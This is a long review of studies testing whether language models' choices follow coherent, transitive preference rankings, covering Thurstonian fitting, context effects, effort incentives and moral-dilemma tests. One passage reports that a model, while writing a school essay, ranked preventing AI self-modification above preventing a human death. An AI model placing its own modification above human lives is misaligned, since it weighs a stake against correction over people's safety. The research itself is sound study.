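Birnbaum's solution is to analyse each session's answers together. He assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a session, which may or may not be transitive, and makes independent errors. He estimates the error rate by asking the same question twice per session. Someone who errs with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces different answers in 18% of sessions. Birnbaum (2021) used this method in an experiment with 22 people and found significant evidence that seven of them had intransitive preferences at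 least part of the time.

This solution doesn't work for the usual test of a language model, in which each question is asked separately so that no answer can influence another. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested Llama models on gambles this way in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. When answers are independent, the three choice probabilities determine how often each pattern of answers will occur, so examining the patterns adds no information. An evaluator could ask all three questions in one conversation, but the model might then adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones.

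### The Thurstonian model

Many researchers skip these tests and fit utilities directly. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Each option has a bell-shaped distribution of utility with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For every comparison, the chooser draws a utility for each of the two options and picks the higher. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also has a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ(x)² + σ(y)². Therefore

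p(xy) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Since Φ(0) is 1/2 and the denominator is always positive, p(xy) is above 1/2 exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y). The model's majority choices therefore follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle, whatever data it is fitted to. Suppose a chooser picks x over y, y over z and z over x 90% of the time each. If the three variances are equal, the best-fitting model has three equal means and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for an indifferent chooser.

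The evidence that a ranking exists is how well the fitted utilities predict the choices, not the utilities themselves, because the method produces utilities whether or not there is a ranking. Even a good overall fit can hide cycles among a few options.

The model's relation to strong stochastic transitivity is less simple. If all options have the same variance, the denominator is the same for every pair, so a larger gap between means always gives a higher probability and strong stochastic transitivity holds. With unequal variances it can fail. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3:

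- p(xy) = Φ(1/√0.5) ≈ 92%
- p(yz) = Φ(1/√9.25) ≈ 63%
- p(xz) = Φ(2/√9.25) ≈ 74%

Strong stochastic transitivity would require p(xz) to be at least 92%. p(xz) is lower than that because the utility of z varies so much, as it might if z were a vaguely described wrong that could be trivial or terrible.

He and Natenzon show that the Thurstonian model does guarantee moderate stochastic transitivity. The strength of a preference is the fraction inside Φ, and r is the smaller of the strengths for x over y and y over z. The gap between the means of x and z is the sum of the gaps for x and y and for y and z, so it is at least r times the sum of those two pairs' denominators. The denominators behave like distances, and going from x to z through y can't be shorter than going directly, so that sum is at least as large as the denominator for x and z. The strength for x over z is therefore at least r.

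Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 would thus refute the Thurstonian model, even though they fit the weak utility model. Probabilities of 0.92, 0.63 and 0.74 would not refute the Thurstonian model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, overlook this difference. They state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they use violations of it to argue that no single noisy ranking explains the choices of seven language models. Their test counts against a single ranking with equal noise on every option, but it can't rule out one with more noise on some options than on others. Ruling that out would take a majority cycle or a violation of moderate transitivity.

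### Testing with a limited number of answers

Even with 20 answers per pair, sampling error alone can produce majority cycles. If a model ranks x above y above z and follows this ranking 60% of the time on every pair, the observed majorities will form a cycle about 8.5% of the time. With seven options and the same 60% probability on every pair, about three of the 35 triads would show a majority cycle.

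In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles violated weak stochastic transitivity, and researchers have since cited the result as proof that human preferences can be intransitive. A later reanalysis with the correct statistical distribution found only one of the violations significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the mixture model. Six of the eight participants had choice frequencies outside the model's limits, but the violation was significant for only one, even though Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices.

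Song and colleagues used Bayes factors to account for sampling error. Each Bayes factor was the probability of the data under transitivity divided by their probability under a hypothesis that allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a factor above 3.16 as support for transitivity, one below 0.316 as a violation, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Testing more options can provide much stronger evidence of a ranking. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices are transitive. If every choice probability is equally likely beforehand, even ideal data can favour the weak utility model by at most 1,024/120, or about 8.5 to 1. With seven options, the maximum is 416 to 1.

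Wasson and colleagues read choice probabilities directly from the model's output, so they had no sampling error to allow for, and each inequality either held or failed. But an exact test treats a violation of 0.001 the same as a violation of 0.5, and a model that is almost indifferent between several wrongs can easily fail by 0.001. Reporting the size of each violation would show which failures are large enough to matter.

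A failed test also doesn't always mean that preferences are intransitive. Forced choices leave no room for ties or incomparable options, so both the weak utility model and the mixture in effect assume complete, strict rankings. Five options have 120 such rankings, but Regenwetter and colleagues note that they have 154,303 transitive relations once ties and incomparable pairs are allowed. A chooser whose preferences form one of these other relations could fail the tests.

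### How people do on moral trade-offs

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 people on moral trade-offs, using a design that Wasson's team later adapted for language models. The choices of all 28 were consistent with both the weak utility model and the mixture. A version of the weak utility model with tight limits on errors did poorly, so these people did not apply a single ranking with near certainty. The mixture did best in a Bayesian comparison of the hypotheses. The researchers conclude that people's moral preferences are transitive but uncertain.

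The human results are the natural benchmark for language models, which did considerably worse in Wasson's test. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the language models' probabilities had to satisfy every inequality exactly, while people's choice frequencies only had to be close enough to the limits for chance to explain the difference.

The human study also had to estimate each probability from many trials. If those trials used different examples of the same moral principles, combining them could have made the mixture easier to fit. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging cannot remove a fit but can create one where the separate examples had none. A fair comparison would give people and language models the same examples, sample the same number of answers from each and combine those answers in the same way.

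## The finding that larger models have more coherent preferences

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the more capable a language model is, the more closely its choices follow a single ranking. They concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Later studies confirm that many models rank outcomes consistently, but consistent ranking is not enough to establish that a model has values. A model could rank 500 outcomes with few cycles and still be undecided on every close comparison, change its ranking when a user gives it a different task, and make no extra effort to bring about what it ranks highest.

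### What the experiment measured

The team tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on the 500 outcomes, using repeated forced choices between pairs presented in both orders. They chose the pairs adaptively, starting with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitting a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the Thurstonian model, and repeated the process. For the same number of queries, this gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

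"Larger" is partly shorthand, because the team ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, not by parameter count, which developers of proprietary models rarely disclose. Models with higher scores were more decisive, meaning that their choice probabilities were further from 50% on average. They also produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability that a sampled triad was cyclic fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. As scores rose, the fitted utilities also predicted more of the choices that the team had kept out of the fitting.

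The team also used linear probes to look for utilities inside the models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, with weights fitted to predict some quantity, here the utility of the outcome the model is reading. The probes predicted choices better in more capable models, where their accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

The results on decisiveness and cycles overlap, because a model produces fewer cycles the more reliably it follows its ranking. To get a cycle rate below 1%, a model that is equally reliable on every pair has to follow its ranking about 99% of the time. The cycle rate would therefore fall with capability even if every model had an equally orderly ranking, as long as the more capable models followed theirs more reliably. But a cycle rate below 1% does rule out the possibility that a model is perfectly decisive but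 chooses arbitrarily in each pair, since a quarter of its triads would then be cyclic.

The weakest models may also have had trouble with the format. A model that picks a letter regardless of the options will do badly on a multiple-choice exam and will also appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Some of the trend among the weaker models could therefore reflect models learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than acquiring preferences.

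### What newer models show

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. The most capable included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

The trend has held up in at least one newer set of models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They had each model choose between two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work to do, and then start on the one it had chosen, rather than asking it about hypothetical outcomes. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Because many of the newer models score close to the maximum on MMLU, the team measured capability with a different index. This makes it less likely that the original trend was peculiar to that exam. But preferences between tasks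 are not moral judgements, and all 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four domains of outcomes involved saving various numbers of people or animals, sorted by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The researchers held out 5% of the pairs in each domain. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4%.

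Some of these predictions were easy because, within each religion, nationality or species, the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved. The rule "save more" would therefore predict many of the choices. There was no such rule for the policies, but the mean accuracy there was still 92.1%, so the models do have orderly rankings of policies.

Larger models don't always have more coherent preferences. When Ajayi and colleagues made outcomes slightly better or worse and checked whether models' choices moved in the right direction, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. It passed 54.1% of the comparisons with reasoning off and 74.3% with reasoning on, about 13 and 16 percentage points more than the larger model. The test is strict, but if coherence simply grew with scale, the larger model should not do worse. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the methods developers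 use to train small models from larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they haven't tested this.

Chawla and colleagues also found that newer models make choices that a single ranking with equal noise on every option can't explain. These results are compatible with a low overall cycle rate, because the two kinds of test differ in how many choices they include between nearly equally preferred options.

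### Why few cycles can hide many close calls

Besides the kayak and the asteroid, the 500 outcomes include receiving $500,000, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a US government shutdown and a 10% fall in global poverty. Some of these matter morally, but few pairs amount to a moral dilemma. A model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, for example, without having a considered view about ethics.

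A set this varied will produce few cycles even if a model is undecided about many pairs. Suppose a model has a firm ranking of the 500 outcomes, except that it chooses at random between any two within 40 places of each other, which make up 15% of all pairs. A triad can be cyclic only if its middle option is within 40 places of both others, because otherwise one of the three is certain to beat both others or lose to both. Only 3.5% of triads meet this condition, and a quarter of those are cyclic, so the cycle rate is 0.9%.

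This imaginary model would match the largest models in the study, even though it has no preference between an outcome and the 40 that rank just above or below it. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal this either, because the correct ranking would still predict 92% of the model's choices.

The real triads may have been harder to rank consistently than this, because the adaptive procedure favours closely ranked pairs. If so, a cycle rate below 1% is more impressive, and a separate rate for closely ranked outcomes would show by how much.

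Moral dilemmas are mostly close calls, so a low cycle rate on a varied set of outcomes is weak evidence that a model's choices in them are transitive. On a test that used only moral trade-offs, Wasson and colleagues found no model whose choices satisfied any of their transitivity hypotheses in all 12 sets of questions.

### What the robustness checks answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos and odd punctuation, rephrased the request, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long, unrelated records of software engineering work. In each case the fitted utilities correlated strongly with those from other versions of the questions, far more than random utilities would. Changing the temperature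 had almost no effect, and changing the number of samples had a somewhat larger one.

These checks are good evidence that the overall ranking isn't an artefact of English, of the letters "A" and "B", or of one wording. But the team ran them on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the rankings of the weaker models in the study may well have been more sensitive to such changes.

A high correlation is also weak evidence that a model orders close calls reliably. If you divided a ranking of 500 outcomes into ten blocks of 50 and shuffled each block at random, the new ranking would still correlate at about 0.99 with the old one, although the order within each block would be meaningless. The checks therefore establish that a model reliably prefers $500,000 to $10, but not that it reliably orders two policies it likes about equally.

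The checks also do not test the effect of forcing a choice. Every version of the question required the model to pick one of the two outcomes. When other researchers allowed GPT-4o to give a neutral answer, its apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared.

Averaging over both orders is the right way to estimate a preference, but the resulting utilities don't necessarily describe the answers a user would get. Suppose a model is undecided between x, y and z and always picks the first option, so that averaging gives all three the same utility. A user who asks "x or y?", then "y or z?", then "z or x?" will get the answers x, y and z, which form a cycle every time. The cycle formula gives this triad a 25% chance of a cycle because it treats the position effect as a series of coin flips.

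The team found that position effects become rarer as models grow more capable, so they matter less for the models with the lowest cycle rates. But Wang and colleagues still found large position biases in several of their 20 models and had to correct for them when measuring preference strength.

### Whether the ranking survives a change of task

Unrelated text before a question is a weak test of context, because the model can ignore it. In practice, people ask models to make choices as part of some larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes the choices. They had five models choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and compared these choices with the models' answers when asked directly. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could write up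 to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. Two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance would produce. The task therefore had a much larger effect than rewording or sampling.

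The second experiment was a smaller version of the one by Mazeika's team. It used 50 outcomes from six domains, including human lives, money, animals and the model's own shutdown or modification. The researchers asked about every pair 20 times in each of the five contexts, ten times in each order, and fitted separate utilities for each context.

The broad ranking was similar across contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, and outcomes such as nuclear war stayed near the bottom throughout. But on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. As explained above, a high correlation is compatible with many local changes in rank. If someone divided a ranking of 50 outcomes into five consecutive blocks of ten and shuffled each block, the correlation with the original ranking would also be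 about 0.96.

Some of the changes involved choices that worry safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a vlog script, and in none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also examined exchange rates, which they defined as the utility of one outcome divided by the utility of another, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the highest exchange rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.47. Sampling error alone would push this ratio above 1, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of about 1.55.

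The 2.47 figure also isn't a change in the number of lives a model would trade. Mazeika's team calculated exchange rates differently, by fitting a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives and then finding the numbers at which two groups have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a logarithmic curve, doubling the utility doesn't correspond to doubling the number of lives. The later result shows that the relative strength of a model's preferences depends on the task. This casts doubt on any single exchange rate, but it doesn't show how much the number of lives would change.

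Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, had the largest share of significant changes in rank between contexts (33%), and Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest (12%). However, outcomes moved by almost the same amount on average, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers were probably less noisy, so the statistical test could detect shifts that it missed in Llama. Greater capability made the answers more reliable within each context but did not make the ranking more stable between contexts.

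A model could have a transitive ranking for each task and still produce a cycle across tasks, like the dissertation adviser whose ranking of meeting places depends on the day. An experiment that uses the same plain format for every question will never find such a cycle.

Changes like these don't necessarily mean that the model's values have changed. A ghostwriter would also express different priorities in a newspaper column and a Reddit post without changing their own. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. In either case, someone who relies on the model's choice gets a different answer.

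### Whether the ranking guides behaviour

A ranking might also reflect what a model knows rather than what it values. A model trained on human writing will learn which events people generally welcome, and it can use that knowledge when asked for a preference. The linear probes can't rule out this explanation, since a model that uses such knowledge to choose must represent it somewhere in its activations. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. One would expect this resemblance if the models were drawing on similar knowledge.

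One way to tell values from knowledge is to check whether the ranking guides behaviour outside the forced choices. Mazeika's team tested this in a limited way by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and comparing the answers with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking isn't tied to the "A or B" format, but the model is still only stating a preference.

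Zhou and Ackerman devised a more demanding test. They asked their seven models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models then judged which of the two entries was better, without being told what the sponsor had promised.

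The models did no better work for the outcomes they preferred, although they should have if they cared about the outcomes. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs of entries a tie. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this could simply mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't recognize better work. To rule this out, the researchers changed the prompt in other ways:

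| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work, and the judges could recognize it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

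The result for harmful outcomes shows that models do sometimes respond to what their work would bring about. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality might be a mild form of refusal, which wouldn't require the model to weigh outcomes against one another.

The experiment is strong evidence that a high place in the ranking doesn't act as an incentive, at least for these models and tasks. It is weaker evidence that the models have no values. A conscientious translator might care which charity received the fee and still do equally good work for either. The models may also have given little weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor. Effort is also only one way that preferences can affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave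 and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The ranking may therefore predict what a model recommends or refuses to do, even if it doesn't predict how hard the model works.

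## Tests of transitivity on moral choices

Unlike most choices in Mazeika's experiment, every choice in the test by Wasson and colleagues sets one moral value against another. The answers of five language models fit a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of choices, and most of the other sets would have fit one if a single answer had been different. The bigger problem was that the rankings of three models nearly reversed when the two options in each pair changed places.

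### Seven wrongs, compared in pairs

The test draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share distinct moral values but weigh them differently. The test covers seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, the team took six one-sentence vignettes from a 2015 collection by Clifford and colleagues. About 30 people had rated how wrong each violation was on a five-point scale, and the team used these ratings to sort the vignettes into six levels of severity. At level one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a US ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). At level six, a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler (physical care) and a mayor says the neighbouring town is much better (loyalty).

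The seven violations at each level form 21 pairs, and the model had to choose the morally worse violation in each pair. Unlike Mazeika's team, Wasson and colleagues analysed the two presentation orders separately. Six levels and two orders give 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model.

The table shows, for each model, how many of its 12 sets fitted each hypothesis and how many of the 420 triads in those sets were cyclic.

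| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture of orderings | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

GPT-5.2 did best on every measure, tying with DeepSeek on the mixture. DeepSeek usually had a ranking too, but its choices always matched that ranking less than 90% of the time on at least one of the 21 pairs.

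The low score on the high certainty model isn't very worrying, because one close call out of 21 is enough to fail. At level one, the human raters gave tied scores to the emotional care and sanctity violations (3.4) and to the liberty and authority violations (3.3). An AI that agreed with them would have good reason to be uncertain about these two pairs.

At least three sets failed the mixture test by only a small margin. They were among the eight that passed the high certainty test, and in those sets the sum in the triangle inequality can't exceed 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is 0.1 above the limit of 1. Wasson and colleagues don't report how large the violations were in the remaining sets.

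### How close the failed sets came to a ranking

Coin flips produce a transitive set of choices among seven options only 0.24% of the time, so 60 random sets would most likely include no transitive ones. Random sets would also contain an average of 8.75 cyclic triads each, compared with 0.65 in the models' sets. Fifteen of the 24 sets that failed the weak utility test had exactly one cyclic triad, so changing one answer out of 21 would have produced a complete ranking.

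Even a low cycle rate makes many sets fail, because a set has 35 triads and a single cycle is enough. If a share c of triads is cyclic and the triads are independent, the share of sets that fail is 1 − (1 − c)³⁵:

| Cyclic triads | Sets that fail |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 41% |
| 2% | 51% |

In the experiment, 40% of sets failed, which would correspond to a cycle rate of about 1.5% if triads were independent. The true rate was 1.9%, because one answer that is badly out of line creates several cycles in the same set. Llama's worst set had five cycles.

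This largely removes the apparent conflict with the cycle rates below 1% that Mazeika's team reported. GPT-5.2 failed two of 12 sets even though its cycle rate was also below 1%. The best models Mazeika's team tested would almost certainly fail an all-or-nothing test on 500 outcomes, since even a rate of 0.01% would leave about 2,000 cyclic triads.

However, the two rates measure slightly different things. Wasson's table lists only triads in which the majority choices form a cycle, whereas Mazeika's rate also reflects indecision. Few of the moral sets produced decisive choices throughout, so they would probably look less transitive by Mazeika's measure than the table suggests. This is to be expected when choices are close. Pokharel and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which models' judgements were more often intransitive when the options were similar in quality.

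Eight of the ten level-two sets failed, a third of all failed sets. In five of those eight, the only cycle involved the same three wrongs: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced this cycle in both orders, and Llama in one. A cycle that recurs in models from different developers and persists when the order changes is unlikely to be a position effect. It could still arise because the models treat the three wrongs as almost equally bad.

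### Reversing the order

The order in which a question mentions two wrongs shouldn't affect which one a model judges to be worse. But reversing the order changed either the ranking or the list of cyclic triads in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level.

That figure counts a swap between two neighbours in a ranking the same as a complete reversal. GPT-5.2's ranking changed at three levels, but only one or two of the 21 comparisons changed each time. DeepSeek ranked the violations in both orders at four levels, and at most three comparisons changed at any of them.

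Llama, Gemini and Grok were far less stable. In each of the five cases where one of these models gave a full ranking in both orders, between 17 and 20 of the 21 comparisons flipped. In the original order at level four, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs and cancelling a blind date at the sight of the woman as sixth. With the order reversed, it ranked the cancelled date worst and the squirrel sixth.

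Position effects could produce such rankings. If a model's choice flips when the two wrongs are swapped, it has given the same answer, "1" or "2", both times. A model that always picks the same position can appear perfectly transitive, so some of the 36 transitive sets may reflect the order in which the wrongs were listed more than any judgement about them.

A fixed preference for one position doesn't explain all of the results. In the original order, the rankings from Llama, Gemini and Grok agreed with GPT-5.2's ranking at the same level on about 87% of comparisons. Like GPT-5.2, Grok put liberty above physical care at level one and below it at level four, and reversing the order flipped both comparisons. A model that chose purely by position would match GPT-5.2 this well only if the original order happened to put the worse wrong in the favoured position. Wasson and colleagues don't explain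 how they chose that order.

A data error could also create mirror images, if someone forgot to convert these models' reversed answers back to the original order. Gemini's results count against this explanation, because unconverted answers would cancel out when averaged over the two orders, but its averages produce exactly the same ranking as GPT-5.2's. The team has published the choice probabilities, so it should be possible to find out what happened.

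### The ranking that averaging produces

Studies of moral judgement often average answers over many examples. To see what this does, Wasson and colleagues took the 12 probabilities that each model gave for a pair of principles, across all levels and both orders, and averaged them. Four of the five models now satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture, and their rankings were almost identical:

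| Model | Average ranking, from worst violation to least bad |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek | physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Grok | physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |

Most participants in the human study that inspired the test also put physical care first and loyalty last. From the averages alone, these models might appear to share a coherent and rather human moral hierarchy.

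Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. Gemini is their clearest example. None of its 12 sets fitted a mixture of orderings, but its averages did. When the order was reversed, every ranking Gemini gave contradicted its average ranking on at least 18 of the 21 comparisons, so a user who asked in that order would get nearly the opposite of its supposed hierarchy.

Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z. The probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 fit the ranking xyz, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit the ranking yzx. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Something similar may have happened to Llama. Its averages contain 11 cyclic triads out of 35, slightly more than coin flips would produce, although none of its individual sets had more than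 five. Inconsistency has other sources too, since Chawla and colleagues found that models' choices about whom a runaway car should hit remained inconsistent even with the wording and order held fixed.

The case for an artefact is much weaker for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. Wasson and colleagues' table shows that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its average ranking at level four, in both orders, although they write that the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. They are correct about DeepSeek and Grok. Across all the sets that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ranked, the average ranking agrees with 87% of the comparisons. It is a fair summary of a real tendency in these two models, whereas Gemini's average ranking hides a contradiction. A reader who saw only the averages could not distinguish the two cases.

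### Whether the models ranked principles or examples

Even a stable ranking of the vignettes might not be a ranking of moral principles. Each principle has only one vignette per level, and five of the six physical care vignettes describe cruelty to animals. The human raters also considered the physical care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level, by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Averaged over the six levels, the human ratings put the principles in this order: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. This order matches the four models' average rankings on 16 to 18 of the 21 pairs of principles. The shared hierarchy may therefore largely reflect how bad these particular examples are.

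A comparison with other work supports the same conclusion. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families chose between options that represented six moral foundations. They picked care and fairness most often and rarely picked sanctity or loyalty. In Wasson's averages, sanctity comes second or third and fairness fourth. One likely reason is that Wasson's sanctity vignettes include a woman having sex with a dead loved one and a morgue employee eating pizza off a corpse.

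Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the models would assign the vignettes to the same principles or give them similar severity ratings. Such a check is feasible, since *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) gave frontier models a survey of 116 vignettes from the same collection and compared their judgements with those of a national sample of Americans.

The problem doesn't affect the transitivity results, which hold whatever principles the sentences represent.

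Wasson and colleagues' results depend on which models they could test. They queried all five between January and April 2026. Because they relied on first-token probabilities, they could not test Claude or let the models reason before answering. Reasoning might have helped, since Tak and colleagues found in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that models complied substantially better with the axioms of expected utility theory, which include transitivity, when they used additional reasoning tokens. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of moral choices.

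### Choosing from overlapping menus

Evaluators can include Claude in these tests if they work from written replies. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested 39 models this way in October 2024, using a method from the economics of consumer choice instead of pairwise comparisons.

The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

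1. withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm
2. let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
3. use personal data without consent for the benefit of society
4. risk harming a few people to save many
5. restrict individual autonomy for the general welfare

Each model first chose its ratings freely in one round, then faced 160 rounds with a budget. In each of these, it had to pick one of 100 options, each a complete set of five ratings. In the simplest rounds, each point of agreement used one unit of the budget, or two units for one of the statements, and every option used exactly 12 units. In other rounds, some or all of the ratings counted down from 5, so disagreement with those statements used the budget instead.

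A violation is a contradiction between choices in different rounds. Suppose that statement 1 costs double in one round and statement 2 costs double in another, and a model makes these choices:

| Round | Ratings chosen | Cost when statement 1 is double | Cost when statement 2 is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 costs double | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Statement 2 costs double | 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 12 |

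In the first round, the model picked 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 when it could have had 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 for less, so economists would say it revealed a preference for the former. In the second round, it revealed the opposite preference. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of choices. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function can explain them.

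This tests transitivity less directly than asking about pairs does. The set of ratings that required fewer units was not an option in either round, because every option required 12. The method has to assume that the model's ideal answer would require more than 12 units, and that the model would use all 12 to get closer to it.

Seror measured the severity of the violations by how far the budgets have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear when the budgets shrink to 9/12 of their original size, which gives a score of 0.75. A perfectly consistent model scores 1. The highest score among the 39 models was 0.417.

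Such low scores don't necessarily mean the models were inconsistent, because even a perfectly consistent chooser could be forced into violations. The budget allows 521 combinations of ratings, but each menu showed only a random 100 of them, so a model's favourite was often missing. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers scored at least as high.

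Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. Two of them, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, also passed at the 1% level. If all 39 models chose at random, about two would be expected to pass at the 5% level. Seven passes are good evidence that some of the models were not choosing at random, but weak evidence about any particular model that only just passed. The test couldn't distinguish the other 32 from random choosers.

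Larger models also showed little sign of doing better. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, passed, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B failed. This could be because the task was awkward, since the models had to pick from 100 lists of numbers without giving an explanation. Several chose "Option 1" in every constrained round, and one sometimes added that its choice was random. A model may therefore have failed because it couldn't handle the menus, rather than because its moral preferences were inconsistent.

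Seror concludes that the seven models that passed behave as if they had approximately stable moral preferences. It would be safer to say that they did better than random. Their estimated ideal ratings were nearly all close to 2.5, the middle of the scale, and the estimates for a chooser with no moral preferences would probably be near the middle too.

### An earlier test with gambles

Before the moral test, Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles. They used five sets of five gambles, each worded in six ways, and compared the answers with both the weak utility model and the mixture of orderings. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct alone. The wording also mattered, since six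 of the 11 occurred when the question gave the odds as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

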